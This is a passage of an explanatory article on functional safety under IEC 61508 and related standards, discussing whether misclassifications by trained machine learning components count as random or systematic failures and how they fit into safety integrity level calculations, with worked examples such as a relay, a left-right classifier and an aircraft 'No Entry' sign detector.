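# Random and Systematic Failures of Machine Learning Components

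## What are random and systematic failures?

Functional safety is the engineering of systems that keep machinery from harming people, such as the interlock that stops a press while a hand is inside it, or the electronics that brake a train at a red signal. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, a seven-part series from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and carmakers and railways have similar standards of their own. Engineers using these standards sort failures into two classes. Random hardware failures happen when physical parts break down, and engineers assign them a rate. Systematic failures result from mistakes in specifying, designing, making or maintaining the system, and engineers counter them with a disciplined development process. Machine learning fits this scheme badly because a trained model gets its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's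 instructions. It also makes the same mistake on the same input every time, yet its makers and users judge it by an error rate.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, such as a stored temperature of 40 degrees when the vessel is at 90. A failure is incorrect service as seen from outside the system, in this example a cooling valve that stays shut. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* paraphrases the definition of failure in IEC 61508-4 as a unit ceasing to be able to perform a required function.

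A fault does not always lead to a failure. A wrong line of code has no effect until the program runs it, and a wrong stored temperature does no damage if the next reading overwrites it before the program uses it. A fault can therefore remain in a system for years before anyone sees a failure.

The standard sorts failures by effect (safe or dangerous) and detectability as well as by cause, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*. A burner switch fails safely if it cuts the fuel for no reason, and dangerously if it cannot cut the fuel when the burner overheats. If no built-in test detects the dangerous failure, it stays hidden until the next inspection or emergency. The rates that matter below are rates of dangerous failure.

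### The two definitions

The standard, as quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" and resulting from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, the contacts of a relay, an electrically operated switch, wear a little with each operation until they weld together and the switch can no longer open. Nobody can predict the day a particular relay will fail, but someone with records of ten thousand such relays can estimate how many will fail in a year.

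A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions that takes the definition from IEC 61508-4. It can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar. For example, a specification might require a shutdown system to act at 150 bar when the vessel's designer meant 150 pounds per square inch, roughly 10 bar. The programmers implement the specification faithfully and every part works, but the pressure climbs far past the safe limit. Replacement is a good way to distinguish such a failure from a random one. If a relay fails randomly, a new relay restores the function, but a new shutdown unit made to the same specification has the same flaw.

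The definition of random hardware failure is incomplete, as Morgan (2018) pointed out in *Systematic and random error in systems*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. Morgan's example was stray photons that flip a bit in memory. The chip has not degraded and works as before after a restart, but the event is hardly a design mistake either. Engineers usually class such disturbances as random, and it makes sense to read the definition that way. A definition in the *Random Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, is wider still and includes slips by people who are tired or under stress.

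### Why engineers count one and manage the other

A relay's wear depends on more influences than anyone can fully describe, including dust, humidity and small differences in the metal. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) gives this as the reason reliability engineers use probability. With many relays of one type in similar conditions, the share that fails each year settles to a steady figure. The usual model uses a constant failure rate λ, so the chance that a relay still works after time t is e^(−λt). Engineers take λ from handbooks or their own records.

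Nobody has a comparable figure for wrong units in specifications. Each project has its own documents and its own mistakes, and people correct the mistakes they find, so there is no stable population to count. In a draft of the standard's next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers instead get a catalogue of measures to carry out. According to Schäbe, groups of experts compiled these measures from experience, sometimes borrowing from standards in other fields. The measures range from quality management and design principles to safety analyses and testing. The aim was to make systematic failures rare enough that engineers could neglect them in comparison with random ones.

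The safety integrity level (SIL) of the function determines how much of this work a project must do. Each of the four levels has a target failure measure. For a function that has to act at most about once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously when it is needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

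| Level | Rare demands: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest rate on the scale, 10⁻⁹ per hour, means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. The IEC's draft allows no lower target for a single safety-related system because the IEC considers these limits to be what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) suggests that traffic lights at an intersection might need SIL 1 and a fly-by-wire flight control system SIL 4.

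The hardware part of a SIL claim is a calculation. Suppose a relay fails dangerously at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the failure goes unnoticed until the yearly test (T = 8,760 hours). The probability that the relay has failed by time t after a test is about λt. The average over the year is λT/2, or about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band.

There is no such sum for systematic failures. Under the IEC's draft, developers who have met all the requirements for the level can claim that the whole function achieves its target failure measure. A SIL 3 claim for a complete safety function therefore combines a calculated hardware failure rate with an expert judgement that a certain amount of care in development is enough to go with that rate. The draft describes its requirements on systematic faults as based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. So the table gives targets for the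 whole function, but only part of the evidence for meeting them is measured or calculated.

### Software, and the use of a second channel

All software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out, and every copy of it is identical. If it gives a wrong result, either the hardware running it misbehaved, which engineers count as a hardware failure, or an input triggered a fault that was already there when the developers shipped it. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore classify software faults as systematic. According to ISO/IEC, work on safety functions centred on random hardware failures when those functions were purely hardware, and moved towards systematic failures as software took over.

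Redundancy, the use of more than one channel for the same function, helps against random failures because two relays rarely wear out within the same interval. If two of the relays above are wired in series, so that either can cut the current, the function is lost only when both have failed. If they fail independently, the average probability of this is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is about 170 times lower than for one relay. Identical copies do not help against systematic failures, because the condition that triggers the fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. Two shutdown units with the 150-bar limit will both fail to act at 20 bar, so the probability that both fail equals the probability that one does. Real hardware lies between these extremes, since two relays in one hot cabinet share a cause of wear, and engineers have separate models for such common-cause failures.

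### A line that was never sharp

Practitioners had trouble classifying failures as random or systematic long before anyone proposed neural networks for safety functions. If the manufacturer rates the relay for ten years and its contacts weld in the fourteenth, the plant's maintenance schedule was wrong, and changing it would have prevented the failure. Strictly by the definition, the cause is systematic. But the failure also resembles a random one, because the contacts wore out and nobody could have predicted the day they would fail.

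Schäbe describes two ways this mixing happens. In the first, the system contains a mistake but no part of it ages. For example, a device cannot withstand a low temperature that its specification promises, so it fails on the first night that is cold enough. The cause is fixed, but the time of failure depends on the weather. In the second, a design mistake leaves a part too weak, and the part later fails through fatigue. The mistake has introduced a random failure mechanism that a sound design would have prevented. On this account, systematic failures also occur at random times, and they are deterministic only in the sense that each can be traced to one definite cause.

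The constant failure rate depends on good practice too. It holds only after the early failures of badly made parts are over and before ageing sets in, the flat bottom of what engineers draw as a bathtub-shaped curve. To keep parts in this period, someone has to run new ones for a while and throw out the weak ones, a step called burn-in, and replace old ones in time. A constant λ in a calculation therefore depends partly on measures against systematic failure. Schäbe finds that IEC 61508 requires burn-in for SIL 3 and SIL 4, whereas the railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 do not mention it.

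Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip manufacturer, takes the argument further. The engineer reviews the so-called random failures of integrated circuits and finds that a wider track or a thicker connection between layers would have prevented many of them. The post applies the same reasoning to sensor noise. A depth camera whose readings scatter by 10 millimetres will occasionally miss an object at the edge of the protected zone, at a frequency that engineers can calculate. These misses look random, but they also result from the choice of camera, since one with half the scatter was available. The post gives one engineer's reasoning and no failure statistics, so it does not establish how many component failures result from such choices. It concludes that the question may be academic, because IEC 61508 has measures against both classes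 of failure.

The safety consultancy exida thinks the distinction matters in practice. According to its *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee decided to count only random failures in the calculation because it assumed that correcting a design or procedure would permanently remove the cause of a systematic failure. exida objects that corrections often do not work, and that companies which label most of their field failures systematic end up with failure rates that make their equipment look more reliable than it is. It recommends counting all failures. exida is a commercial source and this account of the committee's reasoning is its own, but it agrees with Schäbe's independent description of a body of measures meant to let engineers neglect one class of failure. Excluding systematic failures from the calculation was a choice of method that the physics of failure did not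 require.

Whether the choice to count systematic failures was a mistake depends on how stable conditions are. exida holds that the circumstances that trigger a systematic fault seem to arise at random, so ordinary probabilistic analysis covers them. Schäbe agrees that this can be true but gives a counterexample. A trackside device has an acceptable failure rate in laboratory trials, but then someone installs it without proper separation from the high voltage of the railway's traction supply, and it fails at once. The laboratory rate has no bearing on that failure. Counting systematic failures works while conditions resemble those in which the data were collected, but systematic faults tend to appear when conditions change.

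### The coming third edition

The definitions above come from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. The IEC circulated a draft of the third edition's definitions part for a vote in February 2025, and the ballot on the final text is due to close on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page puts publication in early 2027. The list of changes to the definitions part (IEC, 2026) includes new definitions for three classes of software technology related to AI, new terms for the causes of common-cause failure and "various clarifications" to definitions. It does not mention the definitions of random hardware failure or systematic failure. The clarifications could still change their wording slightly, but there is no sign that the committee means to abandon the split or add a third class.

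### A trained and frozen classifier

The learned component discussed most often in this field is a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a camera image and returns one label from a fixed list (pedestrian, bicycle, empty road). Developers choose a general mathematical form for the classifier rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Today this form is usually a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its output depends on the input x and on adjustable numbers called the parameters θ, which number in the millions or billions according to the National Academies. Before training, the parameters have more or less arbitrary values, so the labels are useless.

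Training sets the parameters from examples. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, people supply a collection of n inputs together with the right label y for each. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the network's answer is on one example, and the training program tries to make the average small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

To reduce the loss, the program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower it, then moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and η sets the step size. The program repeats this many times, usually on small batches of examples. According to the National Academies, it rarely finds parameters that bring the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the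 training examples would not guarantee zero loss on new images.

Developers therefore describe the result by its error rate, the share of test inputs it gets wrong. The National Academies describe an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as excellent, and contrast it with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the ImageNet figure is per image, the targets in IEC 61508 are per hour or per demand, and a wrong label need not be dangerous. But at a 5 percent error rate, a model that labels ten camera images a second would produce 1,800 wrong labels an hour.

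A model is frozen when its parameters no longer change in use. ISO/IEC warn that letting a model keep learning after delivery undermines verification, since its behaviour drifts away from what the developers tested. Freezing also removes chance from the component. The starting values and the order of the examples vary randomly in training, so two runs on the same data will normally end with different parameters. Once the parameters are fixed, an ordinary classifier gives the same label for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classifies a very slightly altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. With its parameters frozen, the network will do so every time it gets that picture, though engineers disagree about whether to call the mistake systematic.

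## Is a misclassification a random or a systematic failure?

Engineers and standards committees have given three answers. Some class a misclassification as systematic, because training caused it and only a new model will remove it. Others would count it against the random failure rate of the safety function, because a learned model is a statistical estimate and developers can measure how often it is wrong. A third group puts it in a separate category, because nothing has broken and nobody can identify an error in a document. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but for one simple device, described below, the answer determines whether developers can claim SIL 1 or SIL 2.

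### The case for systematic

AlexNet's labelling of a school bus as an ostrich meets both parts of the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. It has a definite cause, and only a change to the design or something similar can remove that cause. The cause is in the trained parameters, so replacing the network with a fresh copy doesn't help. The developers have to retrain or redesign the network, or keep such pictures away from it.

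Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues this from the experience of software engineers. In hardware safety techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can break and what would follow. These techniques work because engineers know what each part should do and how often it fails. Software failures, however, come from the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and that trying to do so does little to uncover the design problems that cause software to fail. Khlaaf thinks these limits apply even more strongly to machine learning models because of their scale and complexity, and recommends that developers assess risk for the whole system and define the operating conditions for which they designed the model.

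Hunter (2019) was more hesitant in *Failure Modes in ML*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. Hunter thought it was too early to dismiss machine learning failures as "just software or systematic failures", but agreed that they match the wording of the definition of a systematic failure, with the learning process, the environment and the data as the cause.

That cause is vaguer than a wrong unit in a specification. Henrik Putzer, who chairs a German working group on AI standards, says that when a network misreads a medical scan, its developers may have to trace the mistake to the shade of a single pixel. The failure is still systematic, because the definition only requires a cause to exist. Engineers class a program crash as systematic before anyone has found the bug.

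Retraining a model is a weaker remedy than correcting a specification. An engineer who changes 150 bar to 10 bar in a specification knows exactly what has changed. Retraining changes all the parameters at once, so the new model may recognise the misclassified bus but miss a bicycle that the old one detected. exida's complaint that corrections often fail to remove systematic causes applies at least as strongly to retraining.

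IEC 61508 also lacks suitable development measures for AI, since its tables of measures suit software that people write by hand. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project on auditing AI, calls the tables insufficient for AI and proposes new development steps for each kind of AI, with new tables of measures. At a given SIL, these measures should be as effective as the traditional ones are for programmed software.

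Some of the old measures carry over to machine learning. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, an October 2020 white paper by Putzer and Wozniak, cites an analysis by Salay and colleagues of ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart to IEC 61508. The analysis covers 34 methods for developing software units. Most of them could apply to machine learning, and seven would need adapting. One example is initialising variables, which stops a program from starting with leftover values in its memory. This is worth doing, but it will not help a network classify images correctly. Neither document offers evidence that any list of measures makes dangerous misclassifications rare enough to neglect.

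### The case for a place in the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) regard machine learning as the same kind of activity as fitting a straight line to points on a graph, but with far more complicated functions and far more data. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. When a line is fitted to a sample, its slope is uncertain and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. A trained network likewise has uncertain parameters and will sometimes make wrong predictions.

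The standards require a safety system to be predictable. In IEC 61508, this means that measures make systematic failures negligible and that random failures are rare enough. Braband and Schäbe then argue that an AI system can be predictable only in a statistical sense. They conclude that its errors should be classed as random failures, and that part of the SIL's allowance for dangerous random failures has to go to the algorithm.

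They illustrate this with a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number X. Among the left objects X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L, and the right objects have a bell curve of their own. The device answers "left" if X is at most some threshold z. The probability that it calls a left object "right" is then

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

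where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Suppose this is the dangerous mistake. The developers do not know m_L and σ_L and have to estimate them from training examples, so they calculate α with pessimistic values of both. Each pessimistic value still has a small probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, and Braband and Schäbe add 2γ to cover the two.

A SIL 1 function that acts on rare demands may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

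0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

If the developers knew the distribution exactly, an α of 0.025 would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 training examples of left objects, the pessimistic values, which allow for uncertainty, raise it to about 2.6 estimated standard deviations. The device then classifies more right objects as "left", which makes it less useful but keeps the dangerous error within its share.

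For SIL 4 the total is 0.0001, so an equal split allows one dangerous mistake by the algorithm in 20,000 demands. At SIL 1, an error rate of 5 percent, as on ImageNet, would use up the algorithm's whole share if every image were a demand and every wrong label were dangerous.

One objection to calling a misclassification a random failure is that nothing about a frozen network is random. Braband and Schäbe reason that the network's decisions are random because its parameters come from a random sample. But the parameters vary between training runs, while a given car uses one fixed set.

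The randomness has to come from the inputs instead, an argument safety engineers had already made for ordinary software. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) treats the inputs to a program as random. The program then enters its failure states at random times, and the intervals between them are usually exponentially distributed, as they are for a relay with a constant failure rate. The argument holds only if failures are independent and failure states are a small fraction of the total. A camera classifier meets neither condition well. Ten successive images of one pedestrian are nearly identical, so one wrong label is likely to bring several more, and 5 percent is not a small fraction. An engineer could count bursts of wrong labels instead of single ones, but the rate per image would then no longer be the relevant figure.

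*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that all models made by machine learning are stochastic by nature and therefore affected by random errors, whereas ISO 26262 considers only systematic errors in software. It also describes random error as the scatter that appears when someone measures the same attribute repeatedly. Whether a frozen classifier has random error in this sense depends on what counts as repeating the measurement. The classifier will give the same label every time it receives the same image file, so there is no scatter. But if an engineer photographs the same bus a hundred times, the light, the angle and the sensor noise will differ, and so may the labels.

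I suspect this accounts for much of the disagreement about randomness.

Someone debugging the classifier can replay a stored file at will, but estimating the risk of a journey means considering situations on the road, which never recur pixel for pixel.

Braband and Schäbe's calculation holds only if the model has the right form and the training data represent the conditions of use. They illustrate this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics agree to two decimal places across all four, but a straight line properly describes only one of them. Of the other three, one follows a curve, one contains an outlier, and one has a slope determined by a single distant point. An assessor who looked only at the statistics would approve the straight line for all four. Braband and Schäbe warn that such problems leave "systematic flaws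 in the model", so their assessor has to examine the model before allocating any of the budget to it. They add that a plain count of errors is inadequate, because some errors matter more than others.

They also acknowledge that this is hard, since even the left-right device needs complicated mathematics. Field experience could replace the analysis in principle, but they say it would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and that such totals are hard to accumulate. They see two practical options. Developers can use AI where no SIL is necessary, or add a simpler conventional system, with the required SIL, that checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones.

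The best argument for including misclassifications in the calculation holds even if the objection about frozen parameters is correct. Engineers leave out systematic failures because they assume these are negligible, but the developers of a classifier have measured its error rate and know that it is not. Leaving it out gives a figure that everyone involved knows is too low, whether the errors are random or systematic.

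### The case for a separate category

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Training slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS (2022) divide the causes into random hardware errors and systematic errors. The slides then list what this leaves out: surroundings that nobody can fully predict, sensor noise, and machine learning with unpredictable results. Their case study is the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

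A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its central idea is the functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Suppose a classifier recognises pedestrians reliably except when the sun is low behind them. The weakness with backlit figures is the functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. The camera and computer both work, and the program carries out the arithmetic its developers intended.

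Under the definition in IEC 61508, this is still a systematic failure, because it has a definite cause that only a design change will remove. The shutdown unit with the 150-bar limit had no broken parts either, and its failure was plainly systematic. The separate category exists largely because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so the carmakers needed another standard for everything else. To that extent, those who call the failure systematic and those who put it in a separate category are using different words for the same thing.

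The choice of term still affects what engineers look for. A programmer looking for a systematic fault checks the code and the documents. An engineer following ISO 21448 looks for operating conditions that might expose a weakness, such as low sun, wet roads or unusual clothing. For a learned component, looking for such conditions is often more productive, because the parameters contain no wrong line to find.

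ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, builds on this. It has separate clauses on classes of root cause, on classifying errors by their effect on safety, and on restricting "AI output insufficiencies". It also discusses the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments, so such targets are compatible with the carmakers' new vocabulary.

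The German application guide VDE-AR-E 2842-61 goes furthest in giving AI its own category of fault. Putzer, who chairs the group that wrote it, explained the reasoning in *Neuer Standard* (2021), an interview in medizin&technik, a magazine for medical device engineers. He described failure rates, human error, systematic faults, random faults and ageing parts as familiar, and said that AI can add a new kind of fault, "uncertainty-related faults". In a neural network, these arise because nobody knows for certain how the network compresses its data, which features it picks out and how it combines them into a result.

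Putzer and Wozniak treat AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, with its own development process, partly because developers write no explicit requirements for a network and leave them implicit in the training data. At the end of the process, each AI element receives an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value meant to express how trustworthy the methods and measurements used have made it. It is less clear how to calculate this value, since the white paper leaves the detailed definition of its confidence parameter to later publications. Braband and Schäbe had already criticised an earlier proposal of Putzer's, a rate λ_AI resembling a hazard rate, for lacking a concise definition. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems*, the publisher's description of the guide, presents the guide's life-cycle model as a foundation for qualification and approval.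 The model also includes requirements for market monitoring and for corrective and preventive action.

Adler's talk *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* (2022), which refers to the same guide, describes one way to estimate uncertainty while the system is running. An "uncertainty wrapper" surrounds the learned model and estimates the probability that its current output is wrong. The estimate takes into account the limits of the model, the quality of the current input (which a rain sensor can help assess), and whether the system is being used in the setting it was developed for (which a satellite position can help check). In Adler's illustration, the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 32 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. A car could slow down in response to such a figure. A failure budget is only an average over all conditions, so it does not show when the car needs to slow down. The quality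 of the wrapper's estimate depends on the data behind it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, does not choose between these approaches. It has sections on fault models, vulnerability to random hardware failures, and designing AI systems with statistical evaluation, as well as an annex on how far the software requirements of IEC 61508 apply to AI. According to its introduction, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship connects the function's inputs and outputs. People often turn to AI because no such relationship is available.

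According to ISO/IEC, the report is meant to make developers aware of the properties, risks and methods involved. The German standards bodies adopted it in July 2025. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements, but its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can impose them.

### Counting the same classifier both ways

The relay described earlier had an average probability of dangerous failure of 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. Suppose a frozen classifier now decides when to open the relay, and misses 5 percent of the situations in which the relay should open.

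If the engineer counts the classifier's errors, the calculated probability of failure on demand is about 0.054, and the function reaches only SIL 1. If the engineer treats the errors as systematic and leaves them out, it stays at 0.0044. The engineer can then claim SIL 2 for the function, provided the developers apply the measures SIL 2 requires to the classifier, but no established table lists those measures. The function fails on about one demand in twenty either way, so the engineer should count the errors.

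An engineer who treats misclassifications as random in every respect might multiply 0.05 by 0.05, as for two independent relays, and claim a failure probability of 0.0025 for two classifiers. If both run the same frozen model on the same image, they make the same mistakes and the probability remains 0.05. A sensible treatment therefore uses a failure rate, as for random failures, but follows the redundancy rules for systematic failures. Braband and Schäbe's proposal concerns the rate and does not justify the multiplication.

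Whether a failure is labelled random or systematic also affects how the operator responds to it. One welded relay among ten thousand is consistent with the expected failure rate, so the plant just replaces it. A misclassification may also be consistent with the expected rate, but every other copy of the model will make the same error when given the stored image. An operator who records the error as random and takes no further action overlooks a fault shared by the whole fleet.

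### A model that keeps learning

If a model continues to learn after delivery, an error may disappear from one day to the next without anyone correcting it, and a new one may appear. Each version of the model is still deterministic, so Hunter described such a system as one that acquires more systematic faults over time.

The difficulty is greater for the failure budget, because a rate measured before delivery no longer describes a model that has kept learning. Braband and Schäbe require all copies of a system to be similar after training and to operate in similar surroundings, but copies that learn separately will become less alike. At SIL 2 and above, the current edition of IEC 61508 already advises against the related techniques of using AI to correct faults and reconfiguring a system while it runs. Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning against control systems that respond unpredictably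 to their own faults, and do not think it rules out AI as a planned part of the function.

Putzer told medizin&technik that the VDE guide treats frozen and learning systems as different types of product with different rules. For a learning system, the developers might schedule regular checks against a test set, with a person judging the results, or prevent the system from learning from exotic data. Both measures apply whether the faults are systematic or uncertainty-related, because in either case the evidence expires and someone has to renew it.

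Freezing the model is simpler but may reduce performance. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, recalled that NASA had once seen some hope of analysing frozen networks with Liapunov functions, which can show that a system will settle into stable behaviour. NASA had seen no such hope for networks that keep changing, although these had worked best, for example in a project on controlling aircraft with engine thrust.

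### Sampled output and rounding errors

A language model that samples its output brings chance into the software itself. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score s, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature T controls how much the choice varies, and as T approaches zero the program almost always takes the token with the highest score. At a higher temperature, the same frozen model can give a correct answer to a question once and a dangerous answer to the same question the next time.

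A wrong answer produced by sampling is not a random hardware failure, because no hardware has degraded. The developers chose to sample and could stop, which suggests that the failure is systematic. But removing the sampling does not necessarily remove the mistake. If the model gives the right dose of a medicine a probability of 0.7 and a wrong dose 0.3, always choosing the more likely answer fixes the mistake for that question. If the probabilities are reversed, the program will give the wrong dose every time.

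A frozen classifier needs only one trial per image, but a language model that samples its answers needs many trials per question. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question with probability 0.01, a single trial will miss it 99 times out of 100, and 300 independent trials will all miss it about 5 percent of the time. Unlike the classifier's error rate, this probability applies to one fixed input, so it requires no assumptions about how inputs arrive.

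Hunter described machine learning failures as deterministically related to their cause. Ladkin asked whether he was sure, given rounding errors. Computers calculate with limited precision, and a network performs so many calculations that Ladkin doubted anyone could determine the effect of these errors. Hunter did not respond to this point in his next message.

A result can be unpredictable and still deterministic. A processor that performs the same operations in the same order will round them the same way each time, even if no engineer could have worked out the result in advance. Changing the order can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then leaves 0. If the computer instead subtracts 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

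Parallel processors split long sums into pieces and may combine the pieces in a different order between runs. A server that handles several users' requests together may also split the sums differently depending on how many requests have arrived. The same model can then produce slightly different scores for the same input, even with sampling switched off. In a classifier, this can change the predicted class only when the two highest scores are almost equal. A language model is more sensitive because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

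This still does not make the failure random in the sense of IEC 61508. Khlaaf's example of a systematic software failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same variable and the result depends on which part reaches it first. Such a program may run correctly a thousand times and then fail on the same input. Engineers still call the failure systematic because rewriting the program removes it. Developers can likewise force a network's sums into a fixed order, though this usually slows the network somewhat. An error that repeats on the same input is good evidence of a systematic failure, but the definition of a systematic failure does not require repetition.

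If the order of calculation is fixed, an accident investigator can replay the recorded image and expect to see the same label. Otherwise, the model may classify a borderline image correctly on replay, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the model was not at fault. Developers who cannot fix the order should at least record the scores along with the input, so that the investigator can see how close the decision was.

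## Can a deterministic model have a failure probability?

A deterministic model can have a failure probability because its inputs vary by chance. For example, a frozen classifier might miss every pedestrian who has a low sun behind them and detect all others. If 2 percent of the pedestrians a car meets are backlit in this way, the classifier misses 2 percent of all pedestrians, but nobody knows in advance which one it will miss next.

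Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the failure probability of a model f as

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr_X(x) is the probability that x is the next input. Training determines the first term, which stays the same until someone changes the model. The second term, the operational profile, depends on where and how people use the system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity with an integral in place of the sum, and calls it the "probability of misclassification per random input".

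The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its profile. In a town where only 0.1 percent of pedestrians are backlit, the classifier above has a failure probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02, and in a fleet that drives only at night it has a failure probability of zero. A relay's failure rate also depends on heat and dust, but a model's failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how often it receives inputs it gets wrong.

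Pai also proves that this probability equals the model's generalisation error, its expected share of wrong answers on new inputs, which developers estimate with the error rate on a test set. The estimate is valid for the road only if the test set follows the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it often doesn't, because developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for every category. Suppose a model errs on 20 percent of foggy images and 1 percent of clear ones. A test set that is half fog gives an error rate of 10.5 percent, but on a road where one image in a hundred is foggy, the rate is about 1.2 percent. A test set with too little fog would underestimate the error rate.

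### An aircraft that has to notice a sign

Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the formula to an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A deep neural network is used to detect "No Entry" signs, which mark restricted areas, in video from a forward-facing camera. If the system confirms a sign, it warns the pilots. It can also brake by itself, but Pai doesn't analyze that function. The pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

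In aviation, as in IEC 61508, engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware and rely on a careful development process for software. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. He therefore includes the network's missed signs in the fault tree, a diagram used to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure. He acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice, which leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree.

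An earlier safety assessment of the system allowed at most 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this limit because there are two signs per flight on average, which gives the learned component a target of 2 in 10,000.

The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. Pai takes this window from the earlier assessment, which based it on a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and detection from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

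The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so 7 misses mean no warning. Pai treats each image as a separate trial in which the network misses the sign with probability p. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin:

Pr(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

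Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 0.00005. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000. The calculation is attractive because developers can plausibly build such a network.

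### Twelve images of one sign

The binomial formula requires the misses to be independent, but here they are not. The 12 images are nearly alike because they show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so a miss in the first makes a miss in the second likely.

The table gives the probability of no warning for Pai's requirement and for a weaker network with a more lenient rule. Within each column, the share of missed images is fixed and only how the misses are distributed changes.

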